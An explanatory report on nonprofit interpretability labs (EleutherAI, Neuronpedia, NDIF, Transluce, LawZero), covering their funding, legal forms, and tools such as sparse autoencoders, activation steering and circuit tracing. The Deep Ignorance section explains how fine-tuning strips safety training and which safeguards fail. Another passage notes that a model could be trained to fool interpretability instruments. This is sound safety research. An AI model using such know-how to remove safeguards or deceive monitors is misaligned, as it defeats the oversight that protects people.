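# Nonprofit AI research labs that study and steer AI systems in the public interest: models, funding and aims

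## What these labs are and the terms their work uses

A nonprofit lab is a research organisation that has no owners and must spend any surplus on its stated purpose. Since 2020, a small group of these labs and a few publicly funded projects have built open tools for looking inside AI models and for testing and changing how they behave. Most of the work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

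The group includes EleutherAI, which trains language models for other researchers to study, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service at Northeastern University in Boston. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle is the oldest of the group. Transluce builds AI systems that examine other AI systems, and LawZero is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's Canadian venture. All of them are small compared with the AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train and sell advanced models. EleutherAI, for example, has 15 full- and part-time staff.

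"Steering" has two meanings in this field. In the technical sense, researchers steer a model by intervening in its workings to change its answers. In the societal sense, a lab steers AI by influencing how companies and governments develop and deploy it. Transluce introduced itself as a builder of technology for understanding AI systems and "steering them in the public interest", which could mean either. SCAI's profile of Transluce's co-founder, *Jacob Steinhardt*, uses the technical sense when it says the lab wants to make model behaviour "more transparent and steerable". The lab's entry in *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, uses the societal sense when it describes a mission to "steer the development of AI for the public good".

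A reader who commented on Transluce's founding letter gave a small example of technical steering. The reader asked Llama, a Meta model, how many r's are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Transluce's software showed active clusters of units related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. The reader suppressed those units, and Llama answered two. This is one user's report of one prompt, so it doesn't show how reliably the technique works. Technical steering is also very different from the other sense of steering, since correcting Llama's answer doesn't affect how Meta releases its models.

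### Legal forms

In the United States, a nonprofit lab is usually a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts charities from income tax. The IRS, the federal tax authority, requires such an organisation to exist and operate exclusively for exempt purposes, which include science. None of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it may not take part in election campaigns at all. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

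The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), a federal regulation, requires a charity that closes to pass its assets to another exempt purpose or to a government, never to members or shareholders. Private benefit can disqualify a charity even when it has no shareholders. In one of the regulation's examples, a museum sells the art it exhibits and gives the artists 90 percent of the price, and it loses its exemption because the artists gain too much. A charity may run a business that serves its exempt purpose, so a lab may sell services.

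The same regulation defines scientific research "in the public interest" broadly. Research qualifies if the lab makes the results available to the public on equal terms, does the work for a government, or directs the work toward benefiting the public. It can qualify even when a paying sponsor has the right to own the resulting patents. However, an organisation does not count as a scientific organisation if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial share of its patents, copyrights or processes and withholds them from the public. Ordinary product testing as part of commercial operations does not count as research. A lab that only did routine checks for AI developers might have to qualify under a separate heading, "testing for public safety", and gifts to organisations under that heading are not tax-deductible.

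Charities also file an annual return, Form 990, and must open it to public inspection for three years. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, they need not reveal their contributors unless they are private foundations. Siviq's published copy of Transluce's return for 2024 shows that the lab had seven employees, took in $6.9 million, spent $1.7 million and paid its chief executive $168,792. The fields for donors' names are marked "restricted".

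A lab with 501(c)(3) status cannot have owners or be run for private profit, and the public can see its accounts. It can still depend on its donors, who may be few and unnamed, and it does not have to release its code or data. The regulation also sets no standard for the quality of its research.

Some projects without charity status rely on that of a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for them. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common arrangements. In the comprehensive one, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor. The sponsor employs its staff, owns its assets and charges about 10 to 15 percent of donations, and the sponsor's board makes the final decisions about its direction. In the lighter one, the project stays a separate body, and the sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants for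 a fee of 4 to 9 percent. In both, the sponsor legally controls the donated money until it spends or grants it. Neuronpedia is a mixed case, since its donation page, *Decode*, names Ashgro Inc as the project's host, while its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* names a company, Neuronpedia LLC, as the site's builder and operator.

NDIF is another kind of organization, a university facility. It has researchers and a budget, but the university holds the award. HigherGov, which republishes federal spending data, lists the award as a four-year cooperative agreement between Northeastern University and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Such a facility depends on a public grant with an end date rather than on private donors.

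A public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic has chosen, is a for-profit company with stockholders, not a charity. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce this requirement, and the directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require it to publish the report.

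### The argument for separate labs

The case for such labs is that developers earn money when people believe their models are safe and capable, so they have a commercial interest in how those models are judged. Outsiders who might judge them differently lack both access to the models and tools for examining them. Someone without the developers' commercial interest must therefore build the tools and secure the access.

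Transluce wrote in its founding letter that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", and in a later appeal for donations that society cannot rely on developers to "grade their own homework". Few would deny that developers have a commercial interest in the results, but that does not show how much it distorts them. Developers also have reasons to find faults early, since a harmful product loses customers and attracts lawsuits. Transluce reports that its software was used in the safety analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4 before release.

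*Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, makes a more modest version of this argument. It argues that basic safety science is neglected because companies often have weaker incentives to fund it than to improve their products, particularly when the benefits are diffuse or slow to arrive. This is easier to defend because it holds even if every developer reports honestly on itself. EleutherAI's position is easier to defend for the same reason, since it objects to leaving decisions about the technology to the employees of a handful of companies, however careful they are.

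The claim that outsiders lack access and tools is now only partly true. When the NSF announced its grant for NDIF in 2024, it described a platform for seeing the internal computations of the most advanced models as "a capability currently unavailable in academia". NDIF now offers researchers free remote access to large models, but outsiders still lack such access to models that developers keep closed. One commenter on Transluce's letter asked how its tools would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, which nobody outside the companies can download. Transluce planned to prove its methods on downloadable models and then work with developers and governments, so access to closed models remains largely up to their developers.

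The conclusion is the most disputable part. Even if someone other than the developer must do the work, a government agency or a university could do it, and a nonprofit can have commercial ties too. Transluce says that earned revenue makes up about 20 percent of its funding and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use its software. LawZero describes itself as "insulated from market pressures" and, on the same page, announces support from NVIDIA, which sells chips to AI developers. These ties don't show that either lab's results are distorted, but if an incentive alone disqualifies a developer from judging its own models, critics can fairly ask about a nonprofit's incentives too.

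One objection to building the tools in the open is that people will "Goodhart" any public metric, as another commenter on Transluce's letter predicted. The term refers to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. An evaluator who keeps a test private and runs it as a service can at least count a developer's attempts. The worry is serious for fixed sets of test questions, and Schmidt Sciences likewise complains of tests that are easy to "train to". It seems weaker for instruments that display a model's internal state, although a developer could in principle train a model to fool those too.

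### Neurons, features and activation steering

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A language model splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a series of layers that recalculate it. Training sets the parameters, or weights, that govern those calculations, and the weights then stay the same from one prompt to the next. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a number that changes with each piece of text.

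Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and at some word their activations are

h = (2, 3, 4).

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the activations, meaning particular mixtures of neurons, that appear to stand for one concept each. Let the direction for "currency" be v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. To find how strongly the feature is present, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

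h · v = (2 × 0) + (3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5.

A different concept might have the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6). It involves the same two neurons, but its strength in h is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Nobody could tell from either neuron alone which of the two concepts was present.

Activation steering means changing the activations while the model runs. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α is a number that sets the direction and size of the change. With α = 5, the activations become (2, 6, 8), and the strength of "currency" rises from 5 to 10. With α = −5, they become (2, 0, 0), and the feature disappears while the first neuron keeps its value. The later layers use the altered activations, so the output can change even though the weights stay the same. The effect isn't visible if α is too small, and the text tends to become incoherent if α is so large that the activations leave the range that occurred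 in training. The reader who corrected Llama's spelling used a blunter method, turning down whole neurons.

All this assumes that somebody already knows v. A sparse autoencoder is one way of finding such directions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. One half converts h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none below zero and most of them exactly zero. The other half rebuilds h by adding up the feature directions d₁, d₂, d₃ in those strengths. In a common version, training minimises

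|h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the λ term penalises the use of many features at once. If the network has learned six directions, including (1, 0, 0) and v, it can represent the example as h = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × v, with two of the six features active. In real models, each layer has thousands of activations, a sparse autoencoder may learn millions of features, and the reconstruction is never perfect.

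The directions the network produces have no names, so a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and proposes a label such as "currency". The label is a guess, and steering is one way to check it. If adding v makes the model mention money, that supports the guess.

### Open-weight and fully open models

To read or change activations, a researcher needs to run the model's weights or have someone else run them. Outsiders can normally only send prompts to a closed model and study the replies. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. With those parameters, a researcher can compute h, train a sparse autoencoder and steer the model, but the developer may still keep the training data and code secret.

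A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A researcher can find a "currency" feature with the weights alone, then use the checkpoints to find when in training it appeared and the data to find which texts the model had been trained on by then. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with both checkpoints and the order of the training data.

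### Starting dates

- July 2020: Three founders start EleutherAI as a chat server for people who want to replicate GPT-3 in the open.
- Summer 2023: Neuronpedia begins as a reference for the neurons of a small OpenAI model, by the account of Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*.
- May 2024: Northeastern University wins a $9 million NSF grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric, as Northeastern Global News (2024) reported.
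- October 2024: Transluce launches, according to SCAI.
- June 2025: Bengio launches LawZero, as reported by Desmarais (2025), in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer*.

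## EleutherAI: open models built to be studied

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI's chat server in July 2020, when OpenAI gave only selected researchers access to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. The founders wanted a similar model that anyone could download and study. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its working methods, most early members came from outside academic machine learning and were mainly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers in other fields.

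EleutherAI assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and trained a series of models on it. It released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, in early 2022. EleutherAI says GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model.

Volunteers did most of this work outside their jobs, and many of them left. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, which works on making AI systems do what their designers intend. In early 2023, EleutherAI wrote that most contributors could not sustain doing research on top of a forty-hour working week. It announced a nonprofit institute, with more than twenty regular contributors working full-time. Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit ran it, and Leahy joined the board.

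EleutherAI originally trained large models because researchers outside the companies had no other way to get one. By 2023 other groups were releasing them, so EleutherAI's researchers could turn to the questions they had wanted the models for, such as how a model learns and what happens inside it. They still release models, but mostly for experiments.

EleutherAI now has a staff of 15, smaller than the group that started the institute. About a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators work with them on the public chat server, where the institute makes little distinction between employees and others. Anyone can follow the discussions, but the institute asks people new to research mainly to watch.

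### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 language models designed for experiments. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. The researchers prioritized consistent designs over getting the best performance from each model.

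At each training step, a Pythia model processes 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), and the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion. EleutherAI saved a checkpoint of each model before the first step, ten more at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps, for a total of 154 per model. Models of all eight sizes processed the same text in the same order, and a published tool reproduces the text used at any step.

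Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model learns to rhyme. She gives each checkpoint the same test and finds that the model fails at step 40,000 and passes at step 41,000. She can then search the 2.1 billion tokens it trained on between those steps. She can also test a smaller model at step 41,000. It has trained on exactly the same text, so if it fails, the data can't be the reason. Size is the likely explanation, although EleutherAI also varied a few training settings with size.

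One finding in the paper depended on all of this. Earlier researchers had shown that finished models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data. The models available to them lacked frequent checkpoints, so they couldn't see when the pattern arose. Biderman and colleagues gave the Pythia models questions of the form "What is x₁ times x₂?", with x₁ from 0 to 99 and x₂ from 1 to 50. For each x₁, they averaged the model's accuracy over all 50 values of x₂. They counted how often x₁ had occurred in the training text up to each checkpoint and compared that count with the accuracy at that checkpoint. They did the same for addition. For trivia questions, they counted the passages that mentioned all the main names in a question and its answer.

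Before step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training, models were no more accurate on terms that appeared more often in the training data. After that, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on the more frequent terms, while smaller models mostly did not. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth widened as training went on.

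This is a correlation, and common numbers such as 2 and 10 may also be easier to multiply. Models with fewer than a billion parameters rarely got the answers right, so frequency could have little effect on their accuracy. Step 65,000 may partly mark when the larger models became able to do the tasks.

The same paper includes a stronger test of cause and effect. The researchers took four models back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. The retrained models relied less on gender stereotypes when matching pronouns to occupations, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite one. Because nothing else in the data had changed, the pronouns must account for nearly all of the difference. Scores on a second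 bias test also fell, but they were so noisy that the researchers questioned the test's reliability.

A third experiment tested when in training models memorise text. The researchers expected a model to memorise more of what it read late in training. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages from the training data and checked whether the models continued with exactly the next 32. The memorised passages were instead spread evenly through training, so a developer can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end.

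In 2023, Pythia was the only public suite with this combination of sizes, data order and checkpoints. Ai2 has since released its Olmo models with their data and checkpoints.

### Describing features automatically

Pythia helps researchers study when a behaviour appears. Another EleutherAI tool helps them interpret the features that sparse autoencoders find. There are far too many features for people to label, so this open pipeline has language models write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues published it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

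The pipeline first runs the model under study on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then gives a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, a set of 40 short passages in which a feature is active, with the relevant words marked and the strength of the activation included. For one feature, the passages included "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Llama described the feature as active on words for directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

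The last step is to score the description. A language model receives it with a fresh mix of passages and must pick out those in which the feature is active. In a variant, the model judges whether the right words are marked. A description that names the right word but misses the relevant context will score well on the marked words but worse on whole passages, so comparing the two scores helps locate the mistake. The older method asked a model to predict the feature's strength at every token, which takes more computation. It also concentrated on passages where the feature is active, although these make up less than 0.01 percent of the text.

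Some features are easier to describe by what they make a model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that produces words to do with reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. For such cases, they steer the model with the feature and calculate

S = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)],

where p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the description after reading the text. A high S means that the steered text makes the description much easier to guess. Strong steering can raise S by making a model repeat itself, so only scores at the same steering strength are comparable.

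Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing descriptions at $200 per million features, but outside users have paid more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, with $5 spent on writing the descriptions and $45 on scoring them. At that rate, writing a million descriptions would cost about $9,000. The choice of model may explain the difference, but $200 looks like a low estimate.

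The descriptions also depend on which passages the pipeline selects. If it uses only those with the strongest activation, the descriptions tend to be too narrow, but if it samples evenly across all strengths, they can be too vague to be useful. Features that respond to long stretches of text are hard to identify from 32 tokens. In one large sparse autoencoder, 15 percent of features never became active in the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline couldn't describe them. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores of this kind. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing descriptions within one set-up than across papers. The same caution applies to other automatic labels, such as Transluce's neuron descriptions.

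### Filtering what a model learns

The access that lets researchers study a model's weights also lets anyone retrain the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that the company behind a closed model can filter what users send and receive and enforce rules on its use. Nobody can do this for a model that people run on their own computers. Safety training also offers little protection, because it usually suppresses knowledge without removing it. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text) are enough to undo the safety training.

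*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI worked on the project with the UK institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword search cleared more than 90 percent of the documents. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded the rest. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The full filtering process used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

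The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the standard test, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

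The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

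A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the two methods work better together, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The researchers also added false information about the subject to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

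The test questions measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on much larger ones. The method also can't help with models that developers have already released. It suits dangers that depend on a recognisable body of facts, but it is less clear which documents a developer would remove to prevent a general tendency to deceive.

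As it did with Pythia, EleutherAI released the models with their checkpoints, so other researchers can look for internal differences between models that learned the material and models that did not. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the download page for the comparison model, lists 18 models.

### The dispute over releasing models

Critics have objected since EleutherAI's first years that a public model helps people who want to misuse it, for instance to produce disinformation, and that nobody can recall it once others have copied it. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* replied that important safety research, especially on interpretability, requires access to a large model's weights, and that this research should be done before more powerful models arrived. It expressed confidence that models the size of GPT-3 were not "world-endingly dangerous", since GPT-3 already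 existed and had not caused a catastrophe.

They also argued that withholding a model achieves little. They said OpenAI did more than 99 percent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. If volunteers with donated computers could copy it, so could any well-funded group. Leahy similarly told VentureBeat that cheap, convincing digital content was coming whatever EleutherAI did, and that the group's best contribution was to give academics access. But EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

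The argument about research is the stronger of the two, because studies such as the pronoun experiment would have been impossible without the weights, data and checkpoints. But EleutherAI's figures of more than 100 million downloads and 200 papers don't show how much of the use was for safety, or how much was harmful.

The claim that anyone could build such a model is harder to accept. In its own mission statement, EleutherAI attributes the dominance of a few companies to high costs and an "unusual skill set". If those barriers are real, a free download helps people who lack the money and skills to build one. This matters little for Pythia, whose largest model is far smaller than GPT-3, but more for powerful open-weight models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were only six to twelve months behind closed ones. The blog post accompanying their study, EleutherAI's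 *Deep Ignorance*, acknowledges that safeguards become more important as the gap closes.

Biderman answered this objection in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum. She argued that closed models are also unsafe, because users easily get past their safety filters and outsiders can't examine the underlying problems. This is a good reason to distrust the filters, but it doesn't show that release is safer, since a company can repair or withdraw a closed model after someone finds a fault.

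### Funding

The institute's first backers included companies with an interest in open models. The backers named in The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* were Stability AI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the cloud providers CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that EleutherAI could take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI because it had formed a nonprofit.

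A copy of EleutherAI's Wikipedia entry on iiab.live quotes a concern that these two companies, which have raised a lot of venture capital, might influence the research. Biderman and colleagues show at least one close tie by listing Purohit under both Stability AI and EleutherAI. This doesn't show that the companies affected the results, and other researchers can check the Pythia experiments with the published models and data.

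In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $2,642,273 over four years, or about $660,000 a year, for interpretability research by Nora Belrose and the people she would hire. Belrose is a co-author of the paper on describing features. On that schedule, the grant runs out in 2027. Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI had also shared a major grant of computing time on the US government's largest supercomputer with two other research organisations, Mila in Canada and LAION in Germany.

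EleutherAI's recent income is harder to establish. Holdings' *Eleutherai Institute*, a profile on an accounting company's website, dates the institute's 501(c)(3) status to November 2023. It lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000, but gives no year and includes no Form 990 data. If the figures are right, EleutherAI's assets equal less than four months of its revenue, and Transluce's 2024 revenue was more than twice EleutherAI's.

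## Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Fabric: shared access to model internals

Anyone can download EleutherAI's models, but studying a large model also requires computers that can run it and software that records what happens inside it. Few researchers have both. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, so it has to run across several machines.

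Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) tried to measure the effect on research. They took 184 papers about the internals of open-weight models from the citations of one survey article and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied only models that score below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent. The median public model was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times by 2024.

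The cause of the gap is less certain. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so a lack of good models can't fully explain it. But small models are quicker to study, and some have advantages that larger ones lack, such as Pythia's checkpoints, so many researchers might choose them anyway. The figures are approximate, because the researchers estimated missing test scores from the models' sizes.

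Neuronpedia and NDIF both save researchers the cost of running a model themselves. Neuronpedia runs models in advance, publishes what it records and lets visitors experiment in a browser. NDIF keeps large models running and lets researchers send their own code to them.

### Neuronpedia's path from game to research platform

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in 2023 using data and code that OpenAI had released about the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He soon turned it into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players explained what neurons did, and a language model scored their explanations. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to explain neurons accurately. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

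That is a good result for amateurs, although it depends on automatic scores. But people could never have kept up with the millions of features that sparse autoencoders produce. Lin also found that the game helped with only one narrow research question. In early 2024 he closed the game on the advice of the researcher Joseph Bloom and rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. The site gained an API that lets other people's programs look up features and steer models.

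In March 2025 the project released its code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 50 million explanations, nearly all written by language models. Anyone can now run a private copy of the site with their own model, or reuse parts of it.

Neuronpedia now offers more than five terabytes of data. Its models range from the smallest Pythia to Llama 3.3 70B, and recent additions include Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Most of its tools display features, but a newer one translates activations directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes this tool as a pair of models trained together. The first turns a list of activations into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text, which provides a score. Anthropic trained the pairs available on Neuronpedia. They sometimes confabulate, producing fluent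 but wrong explanations, and Lin and Chanin have asked for tests to measure how often this happens.

### A steering session

A researcher can use Neuronpedia to find a feature for cats and check that it does what its label suggests. She chooses a model and searches for "cats", and the site compares the meaning of her query with the labels of more than 50 million features and other directions. She can also enter a sentence about a cat, which the site runs through the model to show which features respond most strongly. This second method can find a feature even if its label is wrong.

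She then opens the feature's page, which shows the passages in which the feature is most active, the words it makes the model more likely to produce next, and how often it is active. She can also test her own sentences. If the feature responds to "the kitten slept on the sofa", it probably tracks the animal, but if it responds only to "use the cat command to print the file", it probably tracks the word.

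Reading the examples matters because the labels are often poor. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled "citation numbers". In the passages where it was most active, the next token was always "8", so the feature was predicting an 8 rather than responding to citations as such. Lin's team wrote a new labelling method that also shows the language model the tokens that come next, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin expects the method to miss subtler patterns in long texts because it often uses lists of tokens without their context.

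The researcher now steers the model with her cat feature. She enters a prompt unrelated to cats, such as a request for weekend plans, and sets the strength, which corresponds to α in h + αv. She also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and the seed, which makes the random choices repeatable. The site produces an ordinary answer and a steered one.

If only the steered answer mentions cats, that supports the label. She should then try other prompts and strengths, since one answer could be a coincidence. As a control, she can steer with an unrelated feature at the same strength. If that also changes the weekend plans but never adds a cat, she can attribute the cats to the original feature rather than to disturbing the model.

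The site saves the result so she can send colleagues a link. According to Neuronpedia, nobody else can browse her searches and steering results unless she shares the link.

A successful session doesn't show that features are the best way to control a model, since the user could have asked for cats in the prompt. Neuronpedia hosts data from AxBench, a Stanford benchmark whose title says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" at steering. The question isn't settled. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford web page about the dispute, mentions a reply paper that argues sparse autoencoders can beat the baselines.

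### Circuit tracing with Anthropic

A feature's page shows what the feature responds to, but not how the model combines features to reach an answer. Circuit tracing is meant to show this for one prompt at a time. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are active features and whose lines show how much each feature contributes to another or to the next word. In a well-known example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin, which suggests that the model identifies the state before it answers.

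Anthropic developed the method, and two researchers on its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open version of the software. Neuronpedia made the software usable without programming. A visitor types a prompt and, after a few seconds, gets a graph in which every feature links to its label and examples. Lin reported that by mid-June 2025 users had made almost 5,000 graphs and the site as a whole had reached a record of 100,000 API calls in a day. Researchers can also upload graphs made elsewhere, as people at EleutherAI and the company Goodfire have done.

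At first the site could make graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Those graphs broke down the layers' calculations at each word into features, but did not break down attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, extended the method to attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could make graphs that include attention for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These show why a feature at one word draws on another word, which the original graphs did not explain.

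Hosting research gives Neuronpedia some influence over which methods other researchers use. On its home page, five of the nine featured releases come from Anthropic or its fellows and two from Google DeepMind, and Anthropic is one of the site's funders. This selection may reflect who produces the most usable research, and the site also publishes work that reflects poorly on its main tools, such as AxBench. But a small team that depends on collaborations will tend to build what its largest collaborators bring to it.

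### How NNsight sends an experiment to NDIF

Visitors to Neuronpedia can do only what the site's tools allow. A researcher who wants to try a new kind of experiment has to write code that reads or changes activations while the model runs. NDIF's software library, NNsight, lets her write that code on a laptop and run it on a remote model.

The paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues includes a small demonstration with Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is "The truth is the". The researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie" rather than "truth". In the version of NNsight that the paper describes, this happens as follows:

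1. NNsight loads an outline of the model on the laptop. It contains the names and sizes of all the layers, but none of the weights.
2. The researcher writes her instructions inside a marked block of code: change these three neurons, then save the model's output. NNsight doesn't carry them out yet. It uses placeholders for the values and records each instruction as a step.
3. At the end of the block, NNsight has a complete diagram of the steps and the values they need. This is the intervention graph.
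4. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF with the prompt.
5. NDIF passes it to a copy of the model that is already running. If the model occupies several GPUs, each one receives the whole graph.
6. The model processes the prompt as usual up to layer 16. NDIF then changes the three neurons, and the model continues from the altered values.
7. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

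The paper also gives a formal definition. The model's own calculation is a graph C = (V, A, E), in which V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows between them. The researcher's change is a second graph with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of arrows connect the graphs:

getters ⊆ V × A′ and setters ⊆ V′ × A.

A getter carries a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back. In the example, a getter takes the activations from layer 16 to the operation "replace three of these with 10", and a setter returns the edited activations to the model.

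The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't copy activations from layer 20 into layer 16 during the same run, because layer 20's activations aren't computed until layer 16 has finished. But she can copy activations from one prompt to another, which is called activation patching. In a second demonstration, the model completes two prompts, which say that the Louvre and the Colosseum are "in the city of". Copying the layer 5 activations from the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Louvre" changes the answer to the Louvre prompt from Paris to Rome. This suggests that those activations identify the landmark, although the demonstration covers only one pair of prompts.

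The graph also makes sharing safer. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code on a model. Such code could interfere with other people's work, so each user needs a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. NDIF instead accepts only a description of operations on one run. It applies them, returns the results and leaves the shared weights unchanged.

Because NNsight used placeholders, a researcher couldn't look at a value while writing code that used it. *vLLM-Lens*, by the developers of a rival tool, describes the graph approach as hard to debug. Code in the block now receives the real values when the model reaches each layer, according to *nnsight*, the PyPI download page for the November 2026 version. Researchers must write their instructions in the order the model will reach them.

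### What sharing costs in speed

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a server used by a single researcher. They timed loading a model and then running activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts.

| Task | Model | Own server | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Loading | Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 70B | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

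NDIF saves time only on loading, because its models are already in memory. Patching is slower because the request and results travel over the internet. With the 70B model, a researcher who runs one batch waits about 3 seconds on NDIF instead of 46 on her own server. If she keeps the model loaded on her server, its total time becomes shorter than NDIF's after about 114 batches, or about eight with the 8B model. According to the paper, remote execution is faster for models with three billion parameters or more, but this can only be true if loading time is included. In a separate test of eight models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, patching was slower on NDIF at every size.

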